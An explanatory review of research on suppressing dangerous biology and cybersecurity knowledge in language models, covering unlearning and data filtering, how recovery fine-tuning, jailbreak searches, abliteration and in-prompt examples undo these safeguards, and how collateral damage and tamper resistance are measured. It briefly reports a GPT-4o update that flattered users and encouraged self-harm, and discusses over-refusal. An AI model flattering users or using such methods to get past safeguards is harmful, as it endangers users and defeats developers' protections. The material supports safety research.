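# Accepting collateral damage to make dangerous AI capabilities hard to recover

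## How dangerous capabilities are suppressed and how they come back

Large language models learn from text, some of which bears on how to make a virus more transmissible or how to break into a computer network. Developers can take steps to make a model less capable of such dangerous tasks. Any such step is called capability suppression, and the knowledge or skill the developer wants to remove is called the target domain. But someone who has a copy of the model can train it further, which often restores the capability. Researchers disagree about how much damage to the model's other abilities a developer should accept to make that retraining harder.

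### Weights, training and release

A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns a text into a prediction of what comes next. Training sets these weights. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the developer has the model predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. An algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. Each such adjustment is called a step.

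Fine-tuning continues the same procedure from the pretrained weights, using a smaller and more selective body of text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained research models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, then tried to restore a suppressed capability by fine-tuning. The heaviest attempt used about 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth as many. Because fine-tuning needs so much less training, someone who could never afford to pretrain a model may easily afford to fine-tune one.

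Whether outsiders can alter a model depends on how its developer releases it. A closed model runs on a service the developer controls, so the developer can patch it, limit access to it, monitor it for misuse or shut it down. *Guardrails Under Test*, from CTC at West Point, defines an open-weight model as a downloadable file that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and pass on. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because copies already downloaded would keep working, unpatched and unmonitored, even if OpenAI took down its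 own. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind closed ones.

### Refusal training, unlearning and data filtering

The most familiar safeguard is refusal training, in which developers fine-tune a model on examples of declining harmful requests. This changes the model's output when a request looks harmful but leaves the underlying knowledge mostly in place, so it is not capability suppression in the strict sense. Earlier research that O'Brien and colleagues quote at the head of their paper describes the usual effect of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain intact. A cleverly worded prompt (a jailbreak) or a little more fine-tuning can get past the wrapper. CTC at West Point reports finding almost no guardrails, in a pilot test for terrorist misuse, on "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models from which somebody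 has stripped the refusals.

Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself from a trained model. The developer collects text about the target domain, called the forget set, and adjusts the weights until the model performs badly on it. The developer also uses a separate set of ordinary text, called the retain set, to preserve the model's other capabilities.

Pretraining data filtering acts earlier, by removing target-domain documents from the text the model first learns from. O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter. A keyword search kept every document with fewer than two terms from a list of suspect biological vocabulary, and a small classifier decided which of the rest to drop. A stricter variant skipped the classifier and dropped everything the keyword search had flagged, 8.42 percent of all pretraining documents. Filtering takes little computation (the classifier used under one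 percent of what training took), but the developer has to commit to it before an expensive training run. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, points out in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024) that the filter has to work the first time, since experiments on smaller models are an imperfect guide. It must also catch enough that a large model cannot guess the missing facts, without hurting neighbouring tasks that the developer cares about.

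### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

To test whether any of this works, researchers need a measure of hazardous knowledge that is safe to publish. The usual one is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Li, Pan and colleagues built it at a cost of more than $200,000 and described it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, with 3,668 questions in the conference version of the paper. Specialists wrote the questions as proxies, covering knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of the dangerous kind, and removed anything they judged sensitive. They kept 122 biology questions private for this reason, and Li and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on these was close to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

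A low WMDP score suggests that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, because building a weapon also requires putting facts together in the right order, which four-option questions do not test. A model can also raise its score without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. For their own tests, they removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

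Along with the benchmark, Li and colleagues published an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which has become the baseline researchers try to beat with newer methods. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still reported its gains on WMDP relative to RMU.

RMU works on a model's activations. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, and the next layer takes that list as its input. RMU fine-tunes one copy of the model, keeps the original frozen for comparison, and minimises

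$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

where

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \text{average over forget-set tokens of } \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \text{average over retain-set tokens of } \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert^2$$

Here $M(t)$ is the model's activations at one chosen layer when it reads token $t$, and $\mathbf{u}$ is a random unit vector that the developer draws once and then holds fixed. The coefficient $c$ sets the length of the target vector, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain term. The forget term pushes the activations on target text towards a large, meaningless vector, so that later layers receive nothing they can use. The retain term penalises any drift from the original activations on ordinary text. In an earlier version, Li and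 colleagues steered towards a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding, until they noticed that the direction made no difference and that the method worked by making the activations larger. The procedure updates only three layers.

The results, in percent correct, show what RMU achieved and where it suppressed more than intended. MMLU tests general knowledge across 57 subjects, and the last three columns give scores for individual subjects within it.

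| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU, all subjects | College biology | Virology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 68.1 | 52.4 | 65.0 |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 63.2 | 25.9 | 45.0 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 88.9 | 57.2 | 84.0 |
| Yi-34B after RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 84.0 | 22.3 | 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 82.6 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
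| Mixtral-8x7B after RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 81.3 | 34.3 | 58.0 |

Scores on WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge, fell most of the way to chance, while general knowledge barely changed. But scores on introductory virology also fell to chance in two of the three models. Li and colleagues attribute this to the retain set. They had collected texts on ordinary biology and computing for it, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia articles, because retain text too similar to the target restored the knowledge that the forget term was removing. General Wikipedia articles, however, contain no information about the boundary between textbook virology and dangerous virology. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the safety gained would justify the loss of general abilities.

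RMU looked strong against people who can only prompt the model. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the unlearned models' activations to see whether the answers could still be extracted, and these did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for jailbreaking text. It succeeded on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned version was still producing gibberish after 2,500. The search was tested on just one prompt from each of the two domains, so this result is only suggestive.

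### Who might retrain a model, and why it matters

Most work on suppression aims to prevent misuse, such as a person without the relevant training using a model to get past the obstacles in building a biological weapon or mounting a cyberattack. Suppression could also limit the harm done by a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers never intended. Roger argues that removing information that is hard to rediscover from scratch would make it harder for such a system to take over, though he does not expect this to hold for a radically superintelligent one.

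The role of retraining depends on why developers want to suppress a capability. If they are worried about misuse, retraining is the attack they are defending against. Misalignment need not involve an outsider fine-tuning the model, but retraining is still useful as a test. If brief fine-tuning on some facts restores other facts that were not in the training data for that test, the restored facts were still in the weights, and the model might be able to recover them unaided. O'Brien and colleagues make a related point about closed models, arguing that resistance to tampering would be evidence that a model really lacks the mechanisms for a harmful behaviour.

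To retrain a model, an attacker needs some way of changing its weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model or steals a closed one can do this. Meta's language model Llama leaked onto file-sharing networks despite a policy of restricted access, and the published version of *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) cites the leak as a reason to plan for weights getting out eventually. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own data without seeing the weights, and Casper and colleagues note that several demonstrations of how tampering defeats safeguards used such services. Li and colleagues answer that the provider can apply unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning, immediately before serving the model. This is a sound answer, but the provider has to repeat the unlearning for every customised model.

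Users cannot retrain a closed model if the company serves it only through a chat window or a plain API, offers no fine-tuning and keeps the weights secure. The company still has to prevent jailbreaks, but for that purpose it may matter little that fine-tuning would undo its unlearning. Even with open weights, an attacker does not always need to retrain the model. It may be easier to switch to a similarly capable open model whose dangerous capabilities have not been suppressed, as Henderson and colleagues observe of access restrictions. The attacker can also supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included the relevant passage.

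### How unlearned knowledge returned

In 2022, Henderson and colleagues proposed that developers train models to be harder to adapt to harmful tasks. Research on unlearning hazardous knowledge grew in 2024, when Li and colleagues introduced the WMDP benchmark and the RMU unlearning method. In an appendix to the same paper, they applied RMU to the open model Mistral-7B and fine-tuned the result on the cybersecurity forget set until the loss levelled off, and the WMDP score recovered. They noted that they had designed RMU for closed models and acknowledged that a method that changes three layers may hide knowledge more than it removes it. Later that year, Deeb and Roger found much the same across several unlearning methods in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024).

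Such retraining, generally called recovery fine-tuning, does not require dangerous text. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which a small amount of harmless, unrelated data was enough to bring back the suppressed capability. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that adversarial fine-tuning had consistently undone the leading methods within dozens of steps. The best resistance that outside testers had confirmed was several hundred steps, and Casper and colleagues estimated that even thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They added that methods that resist for longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

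That last observation could mean that durable removal requires damage, or merely that the methods are crude. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning with no detected loss in unrelated abilities, even though the filters deliberately erred towards discarding too much. Barez and colleagues, however, warn that much of the knowledge in question is useful as well as dangerous, so removing it could seriously harm legitimate work. If anyone holding the weights can easily undo a removal that targets only the dangerous part, should developers accept wider damage to the model to make the capability harder to recover?

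## What counts as collateral damage and how it is measured

Collateral damage is any loss of performance that suppression causes on tasks the developer wants the model to keep doing well. Those tasks make up the retained domain, and the part of it closest to the target is the adjacent domain. If the target is knowledge useful for biological weapons, the adjacent domain includes ordinary virology and immunology. The developer has to define the retained domain before suppressing anything, based on what people will use the model for. Otherwise the developer could discount any damage by claiming afterwards that nobody had wanted the lost abilities.

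### Spillover, broad removal and conditional degradation

A group of vaccine researchers might use an open-weight model to summarise papers, plan experiments and interpret data on immune responses. If the model's developer tries to suppress weapons-relevant virology, the researchers could lose out in three different ways.

Unintended spillover occurs when the developer targets only weapons-relevant knowledge but also damages knowledge that the researchers rely on. It hurts the researchers from the day of release. Since nobody knows which topics it has reached, they may trust a wrong answer to a question the original model would have answered correctly. The collapse of introductory virology scores after RMU is an example.

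A developer may instead decide that the dangerous knowledge can't safely be separated from what surrounds it, and remove most of virology on purpose. This also hurts virology researchers from the day of release, probably more than unintended damage does. But the developer knows roughly what is missing and can say so in the model's documentation, so researchers can choose another tool. The stricter of the two filters that O'Brien and colleagues built was closer to this approach.

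The self-destructing models of Henderson and colleagues are based on conditional degradation, which means that a model's general ability should fail only if someone retrains it for harm. Researchers who only prompt the model are unaffected, but those who fine-tune it on their own virology papers risk setting off the failure, because that training may look too much like harmful retraining.

People often conflate these cases when they argue about whether damage is worth having. For example, an experiment in which spillover fails to make a capability harder to recover is only weak evidence that broad removal would fail too. Spillover destroys material indiscriminately, whereas a developer who removes material broadly can choose to remove what an attacker would need to rebuild the capability.

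### Why general benchmarks miss the damage

Developers usually check for damage with the average score on MMLU. If its 57 subjects were equally large, one of them could fall from a perfect score to chance, a loss of 75 points, and the average would drop by only 1.3 points. This is why RMU could halve Zephyr-7B's virology score while the model's MMLU score changed by only one point.

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, tested for damage closer to the targeted knowledge. They used "boundary" questions, which are harmless but cover the same specialist subjects as the WMDP benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sorted the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions into 25 categories per domain, then wrote four safe multiple-choice questions for each category, imitating the depth and phrasing of the originals. This produced 100 questions per domain. Three language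 models, including GPT-5.2, checked both sets for accuracy and safety. A human expert checked only the cybersecurity set, because reviewing the biology questions would have taken too much time from highly specialised experts.

The table gives some of the biology results in percent correct. ELM trains a model to answer questions about the target topic as a novice would, and SimNPO trains it against giving the unwanted answers.

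| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU | School and college biology | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9 | 58.7 | 72.0 | 98 |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 31.7 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 47 |
| Zephyr-7B after ELM | 26.6 | 52.8 | 46.3 | 28 |
| Zephyr-7B after SimNPO | 45.6 | 47.4 | 60.1 | 67 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1 | 60.1 | 74.7 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B after RMU | 25.0 | 40.2 | 37.9 | 26 |
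| Llama-3-8B after ELM | 33.2 | 53.9 | 66.3 | 48 |

Diamant and colleagues summarise the effect of RMU on Zephyr-7B as a drop of roughly 1% on MMLU, 3% on its biology subset and 51% on the boundary questions, all in percentage points. Relative to the original scores, the losses are 1.8, 4.0 and 52 percent. Neither measure accounts for the 25 percent that guessing earns on four-option questions. As a share of the original margin above guessing, the losses are about 3 percent on MMLU, 6 percent on school and college biology, and 70 percent on the boundary questions.

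With only 100 questions, a score of 47 could be off by about ten points either way, which is far too little to explain the 51-point drop. The starting score of 98 percent is more suspicious, because the questions are meant for people with doctorates and Zephyr-7B gets only 72 percent on school and college biology. Something in the wording may give the answers away, much as the longest option often does in WMDP itself. If so, some of the drop may reflect a lost ability to interpret the questions rather than lost knowledge of biology, though the vaccine researchers would still get a bad answer.

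General benchmarks sometimes reveal the damage. RMU lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score by 20 points, which no developer would overlook. But these benchmarks can also rank methods wrongly. On Zephyr-7B, SimNPO did the second-worst damage to MMLU of the five methods tested and the least damage to the boundary questions, although it also left more hazardous knowledge behind than any other method. Diamant and colleagues tuned several of the methods themselves by trading off WMDP scores against MMLU. That tuning did not favour settings that spare the boundary questions, and a developer who tunes the same way will have the same problem.

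Boundary questions sample one narrow ring around the target. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, instead measured damage as a curve. They reduced the WMDP biology questions to 584 topics, retrieved the Wikipedia articles closest to each topic, and had a language model write five questions per article, for 352,961 questions in total. They define the ripple effect at distance $x$ from a target concept $c$ as

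$$\mathcal{R}_c(x) = \text{average over concepts } c' \text{ at distance } x \text{ of } \big[\,U(\theta, c') - U(\theta', c')\,\big]$$

where $\theta$ is the original model, $\theta'$ is the model after suppression, and $U$ is accuracy on questions about the concept. A perfectly precise method would give a curve that is high at the target and drops to zero straight after it.

None of the eight methods tested on Llama-3-8B came close to that. Accuracy fell most on topics closest to the target and, for nearly all methods, recovered on more distant ones. The recovery was smooth for ELM. With TAR, which was designed to withstand tampering, accuracy dropped steeply and stayed low even on remote topics.

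Rinberg and colleagues found that accuracy fell much less on even the nearest neighbours of the WMDP questions than on the WMDP questions themselves, which seems to contradict the boundary results. The most likely explanation is the wording. GPT-5.2 was told to imitate WMDP's style when it wrote the boundary questions, while the *RippleBench* questions come from encyclopedia articles. If unlearning depends partly on wording, it would degrade answers to a vaccine researcher writing in technical language more than answers to a student asking about the same virus in plain words.

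### Damage is not entanglement

Entanglement is the degree to which the target and the retained domain share representations, pathways or parameters inside a model. It exists before any suppression, whereas damage is a result of suppression. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) gives three causes of entanglement: harmless and hazardous texts share a vocabulary, the early layers of a network process them in much the same way, and networks store more features than they have dimensions, so single neurons serve several concepts. Some entanglement reflects real dependence between ideas, but some does not. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a method may suppress knowledge of two researchers together merely because their names often appear together in the training text.

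It is tempting to read damage as a measurement of entanglement, and to conclude from a large loss that the dangerous knowledge could not have come out cleanly. There is some support for this. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, had models unlearn 100 small sets of Wikipedia passages and compared the effect on the passages themselves, on other text about the same subject, and on unrelated text. Their main measure was perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. They express the damage to an evaluation set $e$ relative to the forgetting achieved on the forget set $f$:

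$$g(S) = \ln \frac{\text{perplexity on } S \text{ once unlearning is done}}{\text{perplexity on } S \text{ in the original model}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{g(e)}{g(f)}$$

A value of 0 means no damage to the evaluation set, and a value of 1 means as much damage as to the target. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose on average 4.97-fold on the forgotten passages, 3.49-fold on passages about the same subject and 2.31-fold on passages about unrelated subjects, giving ratios of about 0.78 and 0.52. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points, in the same order, so the damage looked much smaller relative to the forgetting. The test used gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set without protecting performance on other data.

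Su and colleagues then tried to predict the ratio before unlearning, using features of the texts such as their length and the distance between the two sets. Across six combinations of model and method, their best predictors explained between 53 and 87 percent of the variation on subjects left out of the predictors' training data. So damage partly follows from relations that exist before unlearning. However, the predictors were based on the similarity of the texts, not the model's internals, and that similarity is at most a stand-in for entanglement.

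Other results show that the damage depends heavily on the method. Rinberg and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more model families and found that the curves for ELM and RMU hardly changed across models, while different methods applied to the same model gave different curves. They conclude that the ripple effect is a property of the method. That goes a little too far, since four models trained on similar text may be entangled in similar ways, and researchers have needed a controlled experiment to vary entanglement itself. Still, the results show that heavy damage is poor evidence that the dangerous part was inseparable, because the developer may just have used a clumsy method.

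### Two attempts to spare the neighbourhood

Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, argue that the trouble with RMU lies in the random vector it uses as a destination for activations. After RMU, any prompt that resembles the target can send the model into a region that its later layers never learned to read. Their method gives the activations somewhere sensible to go. It collects activations from ordinary text at one layer and picks 5,000 well-spread examples as anchors. For each token of forget-set text, it finds the nearest anchors (three, for Zephyr-7B) and pulls the activation $u$ towards them by minimising

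$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}} = \text{average over forget-set tokens of } \sum_j \alpha_j \big(1 - \cos(u, r_j)\big)$$

where $r_j$ are the chosen anchors and the weights $\alpha_j$ favour the closest ones. A second term, at the layer above, keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were in the original model.

On Zephyr-7B, the unlearning methods RA² and RMU remove hazardous knowledge about equally well (29.8 and 28.6 percent on WMDP biology) and leave almost the same MMLU scores (56.6 and 56.5). When a hazardous WMDP question precedes the MMLU question, the original model scores 55.9, the RA² model 42.2 and the RMU model 29.5, which is not far above guessing. In another example, both models correctly named the pigment that makes plants green. When a short preface about a biosecurity review came before the question, the RA² model still answered chlorophyll, but the RMU model produced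 "This is a saaaa".

Ling and colleagues also reversed the pull, pushing activations away from the anchors with the same strength. Forgetting and MMLU scores barely changed, but accuracy after a hazardous question fell from 44.6 to 25.9 percent. The model and data were also practically the same, so the extra damage came from the direction of the update.

These tests put harmless questions from across MMLU next to hazardous text. One of the printed examples is about abstract algebra. RA² would therefore help vaccine researchers whose prompts mention dangerous pathogens in passing. But the boundary questions of Diamant and colleagues would test more directly whether it preserves what the model knows about viruses.

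Ling and colleagues also question the baseline. Comparing a suppressed model with the original counts every difference as damage, including differences that would follow from not knowing the target. A fairer reference might be a model that never learned it. They therefore used two models from O'Brien and colleagues, one trained on filtered data and a counterpart trained without the filter, and compared answers to 3,000 MMLU questions that each followed a hazardous one. RA²'s answers lay closer to those of the two reference models than any other unlearning method's did. This evidence is at most suggestive, because it comes from a t-SNE plot, which reduces many dimensions to two and does not preserve distances reliably. The reference is also biased, because O'Brien and colleagues set their filters to discard too much. A model trained on the filtered data lacks some harmless virology, so a method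 that matched it would look undamaged even if it had removed knowledge that vaccine researchers need.

Ronchetti protects the neighbourhood with a geometric constraint. The method runs harmless questions, each one paired with a hazardous counterpart, through the model and records the activations entering certain layers. It then finds the directions $V$ that account for 95 percent of their variation, and allows only weight changes that ignore those directions:

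$$P = I - VV^\top, \qquad \Delta W \, P \, h = 0 \ \text{ for every activation } h \text{ in the span of } V$$

In the layers Ronchetti edited, the harmless questions took up only 8 percent of the dimensions on average, which seems to leave plenty of room to remove the hazardous part.

On Qwen3.5-4B, the method cut the share of hazardous requests the model complied with from 22.5 to 3.9 percent, and the model still complied with every harmless one. Its MMLU score fell by about one point. But its score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3 to 48.0, so the knowledge was still there, and Ronchetti acknowledges that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing. On Granite-4.2-3B, the WMDP score fell further, from 38.4 to 28.1, but MMLU also fell, from 52.4 to 32.3. The reported "boundary accuracy", which is the share of harmless requests the model does not refuse, stayed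 above 99 percent on both models. It can miss a loss of capability because a model can comply with a request and still answer it badly.

### Hard cases

Suppose suppression removes a fact about how a family of viruses enters human cells. The fact is harmless in itself and vaccine researchers use it constantly, but someone building a weapon would also need it. Ling and colleagues call an answer benign if it neither conveys the knowledge marked for removal nor helps anyone infer or retrieve it. By that standard the fact is not benign, and losing it would not count as damage. But the standard has no clear limit, because a great deal of undergraduate biology helps someone infer something dangerous. Rinberg and colleagues, following Barez and colleagues, note that models can rebuild a removed capability from harmless fragments, so fully removing the capability would mean removing the fragments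 too. That is a reason to remove the fact, but vaccine researchers are worse off without it, whatever an attacker might have done with it. Their loss should count as collateral damage, which the developer can then argue is worth accepting.

Over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, also counts as collateral damage if suppression caused it. A refusal is as useless to the researchers as missing knowledge, though it is easier to notice than a wrong answer. Only the increase over the original model's refusals counts. Over-refusal needs its own measurement because multiple-choice tests are usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the letters A to D, so the model has no chance to refuse. It is also the hardest kind of damage to justify for a developer worried about retraining, since an attacker can remove the refusals and find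 the knowledge intact.

The last case is a loss that the user can reverse. After ELM, Zephyr-7B answered 28 percent of the biology boundary questions correctly. When Diamant and colleagues put a few solved boundary questions before each new one, it answered 93 percent correctly. The original loss still counts because most people don't add solved examples to their questions, but the vaccine researchers could learn to do so. An attacker could too, and the same kind of harmless examples in the prompt raised the model's score on the hazardous WMDP questions from 26.6 to 47.1 percent.

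## What it means for a capability to be hard to recover

Developers accept collateral damage to make it harder for an attacker to recover the dangerous capability. The effort an attacker needs is about as difficult to measure as the damage. Researchers usually count fine-tuning steps, and they report that suppressed models can withstand anywhere from a few dozen to 10,000. These figures are hard to compare because the attacks, the step sizes and the criteria for when the capability has returned all differ.

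### One attack or every attack

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a formal definition of recovery cost. Let $\theta$ be the released weights, $\theta_t$ the weights after $t$ updates of fine-tuning on a dataset from the target domain, and $\mathcal{L}$ the average loss on that dataset. An attack $\mathcal{A}$ fixes how the fine-tuning proceeds, including which weights change, by what rule, and what is left to chance, such as the order of the examples. The recovery cost against that attack is

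$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A}) = \min\{\,t : \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\}$$

This is the number of updates after which the expected loss, averaged over the attack's random choices, first falls to a threshold $\epsilon$. If it never does, the cost is infinite. For a family of attacks $\mathfrak{A}$, the cost is that of the quickest attack in the family:

$$\tau^{\epsilon}_{\mathfrak{A}}(\theta) = \inf_{\mathcal{A}\in\mathfrak{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A})$$

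If one attack recovers the capability after 1,000 updates, the fastest attack in the family needs at most 1,000. But when an attack fails for 1,000 updates, that doesn't establish a minimum for the family, because an untested attack may be faster. So a developer who tests too few attacks can easily overestimate a model's resistance, but not underestimate it.

The average in the first formula also does not account for the fact that a real attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, showed how much this matters by retesting two defences, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise, an earlier method of Rosati's, trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful text into noise. TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), first unlearns the target domain and then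 trains the model further against simulated attacks. According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's developers tested it against 28 attacks and claimed it resisted as many as 5,000 steps.

The original RepNoise tests always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates they tried, the most successful run left the model about as harmful as one with no defence. They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each. The TAR paper had reported that two of these failed completely and the third brought accuracy on the WMDP biology questions back to about 45 percent. In the repeats, the best run of every attack passed 60 percent, close to the score of the original model. The published numbers fell within the range of the repeats, so nobody had misreported anything, but each number came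 from a single run and results varied widely between runs.

Small changes to the training schedule then made the attack on TAR succeed consistently. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR had worked mainly by making the first few updates unstable, which would reflect a weakness of particular attacks rather than a property of the model's knowledge. They also object that the TAR paper's main table reported the mean over all 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on the same kind of fine-tuning with the same data. A mean is informative about users who might remove a safeguard by accident, but someone trying to remove it needs only one attack that works.

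Qi and colleagues suggest that developers limit their claims as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will hold for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common tools, but it doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. In the abstract of the conference version of the TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) claim resistance to "hundreds of steps", which is closer to what outsiders have found.

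### Recovery into a model that still works

Under both formulas, an attack would count as successful even if it left the model able only to answer questions about the target domain. Such a model would be of little use to an attacker, who also needs it to reason, follow instructions and write coherently. Rosati and colleagues note that the definition can account for this by considering only attacks that keep the loss of usefulness within a fixed limit.

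In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set that limit at 10 percent. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, searched through 40 variants of each, and counted a variant only if it lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by at most a tenth. Without the limit, the search sometimes selected attacks that ruined the model. Qwen3-8B, for example, became more likely to answer harmful requests, but its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59 to 18 percent. With the limit, at least one attack still worked on every model, leaving it with a score above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

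That result is about refusals, however. The scale measures how fully a model complies with harmful requests, and Hossain and colleagues did not test models that lack the relevant knowledge. The rule about usefulness also applies to capability suppression, but the failure of all 21 models does not show that suppression would fail.

The limit also ignores any damage the defence did before the attack, because it only compares the model before and after the attack. TAR reduced the worst harmfulness score of a Llama model by 0.12 relative to the undefended version. But even before any attack, the defended model scored about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended one scored about 45 percent. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of the difference to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers. A developer therefore has to measure general ability twice, at release to find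 the collateral damage and after the attack to see whether the attacker got a working model.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, try to combine safety and ability in one number. They test the model every 100 steps during an attack of $T = 500$ steps and calculate

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

where safety is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong and capability is its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. They report the result on a scale from 0 to 1. Measuring throughout the attack has an obvious advantage, since a model that holds for 400 steps and then gives way is harder to attack than one that gives way at step 50, even if both end up in the same place.

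TAR scored 0.145, the lowest of the 11 models, while an undefended Llama model of the same size scored 0.316. TAR's average safety was high, at 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. Random guessing on four-option questions would give a safety score of 0.75, so the TAR model was probably often failing to give any valid answer.

The product measures more than resistance to tampering, though. Phi-3-Mini ranked first without any defence against tampering, because a model scores well if it is generally capable and has little knowledge of hazardous biology to begin with. If a model's general ability collapses during the attack, its *TamperTest* score falls, whereas *TamperBench* would count the attack as a failure. *TamperBench*'s approach is the right one for a developer trying to prevent misuse, and the difference determines how models designed to fail when retrained for harm are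 rated.

These results also help in judging the remark by Casper and colleagues that defences which hold for longer tend to reduce a model's general knowledge and fluency. They cite 13 papers for the limit of several hundred steps but only two for this loss, one of which is the paper by Qi and colleagues. Qi and colleagues found that TAR lost ability on a wider range of tasks than its developers had tested, and that its second version reacted to harmless biology questions as if they were dangerous. Hossain and colleagues and Dahlgren and Muhamed have since confirmed that TAR is a badly damaged model. But TAR resisted some attacks and failed against others that were hardly different. Since a defence can do a great deal of damage and still be weak, TAR is poor evidence that a strong defence has to damage the model.

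### What 10,000 steps cost

The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues are the main exception to the figure of several hundred steps. The heaviest attack trained them on two full passes through the 24,453 scientific documents in the WMDP biology forget set, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that the models resisted throughout, for more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes target text. The 10,000 steps are the length of the test, not the point at which the capability fully returned. The result also comes from the models' own developers, so it is not directly comparable with numbers that outsiders have confirmed.

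A second test, fine-tuning on harmless text, is more informative about what filtering does. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions did not change. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on its own retain set, the harmless text its developers had used to preserve its other abilities, and it regained most of its accuracy on WMDP biology. So TAR had only suppressed the knowledge, whereas the filtered models seem to lack it.

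The filter achieved this by discarding a lot of harmless text. In the last phase of pretraining, when developers use higher-quality and more specialised documents, the keyword search flagged 9.36 percent of the documents, and the strong filter discarded them all. The weaker version used a classifier to check the flagged documents and discarded only 4.96 percent of the total. The classifier would therefore have kept nearly half of what the strong filter discarded. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the people behind the filter, acknowledge that it removed many benign documents.

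O'Brien and colleagues tested unrelated abilities on MMLU without its biology subjects and on three benchmarks of common sense and language, and found that these abilities did not suffer. They scored the biology subjects separately and limited their claim to abilities outside biology. None of their tests resembles the boundary questions of Diamant and colleagues. The results therefore show that broad filtering can do very little damage to abilities far from the target, but they don't show what a vaccine researcher would lose.

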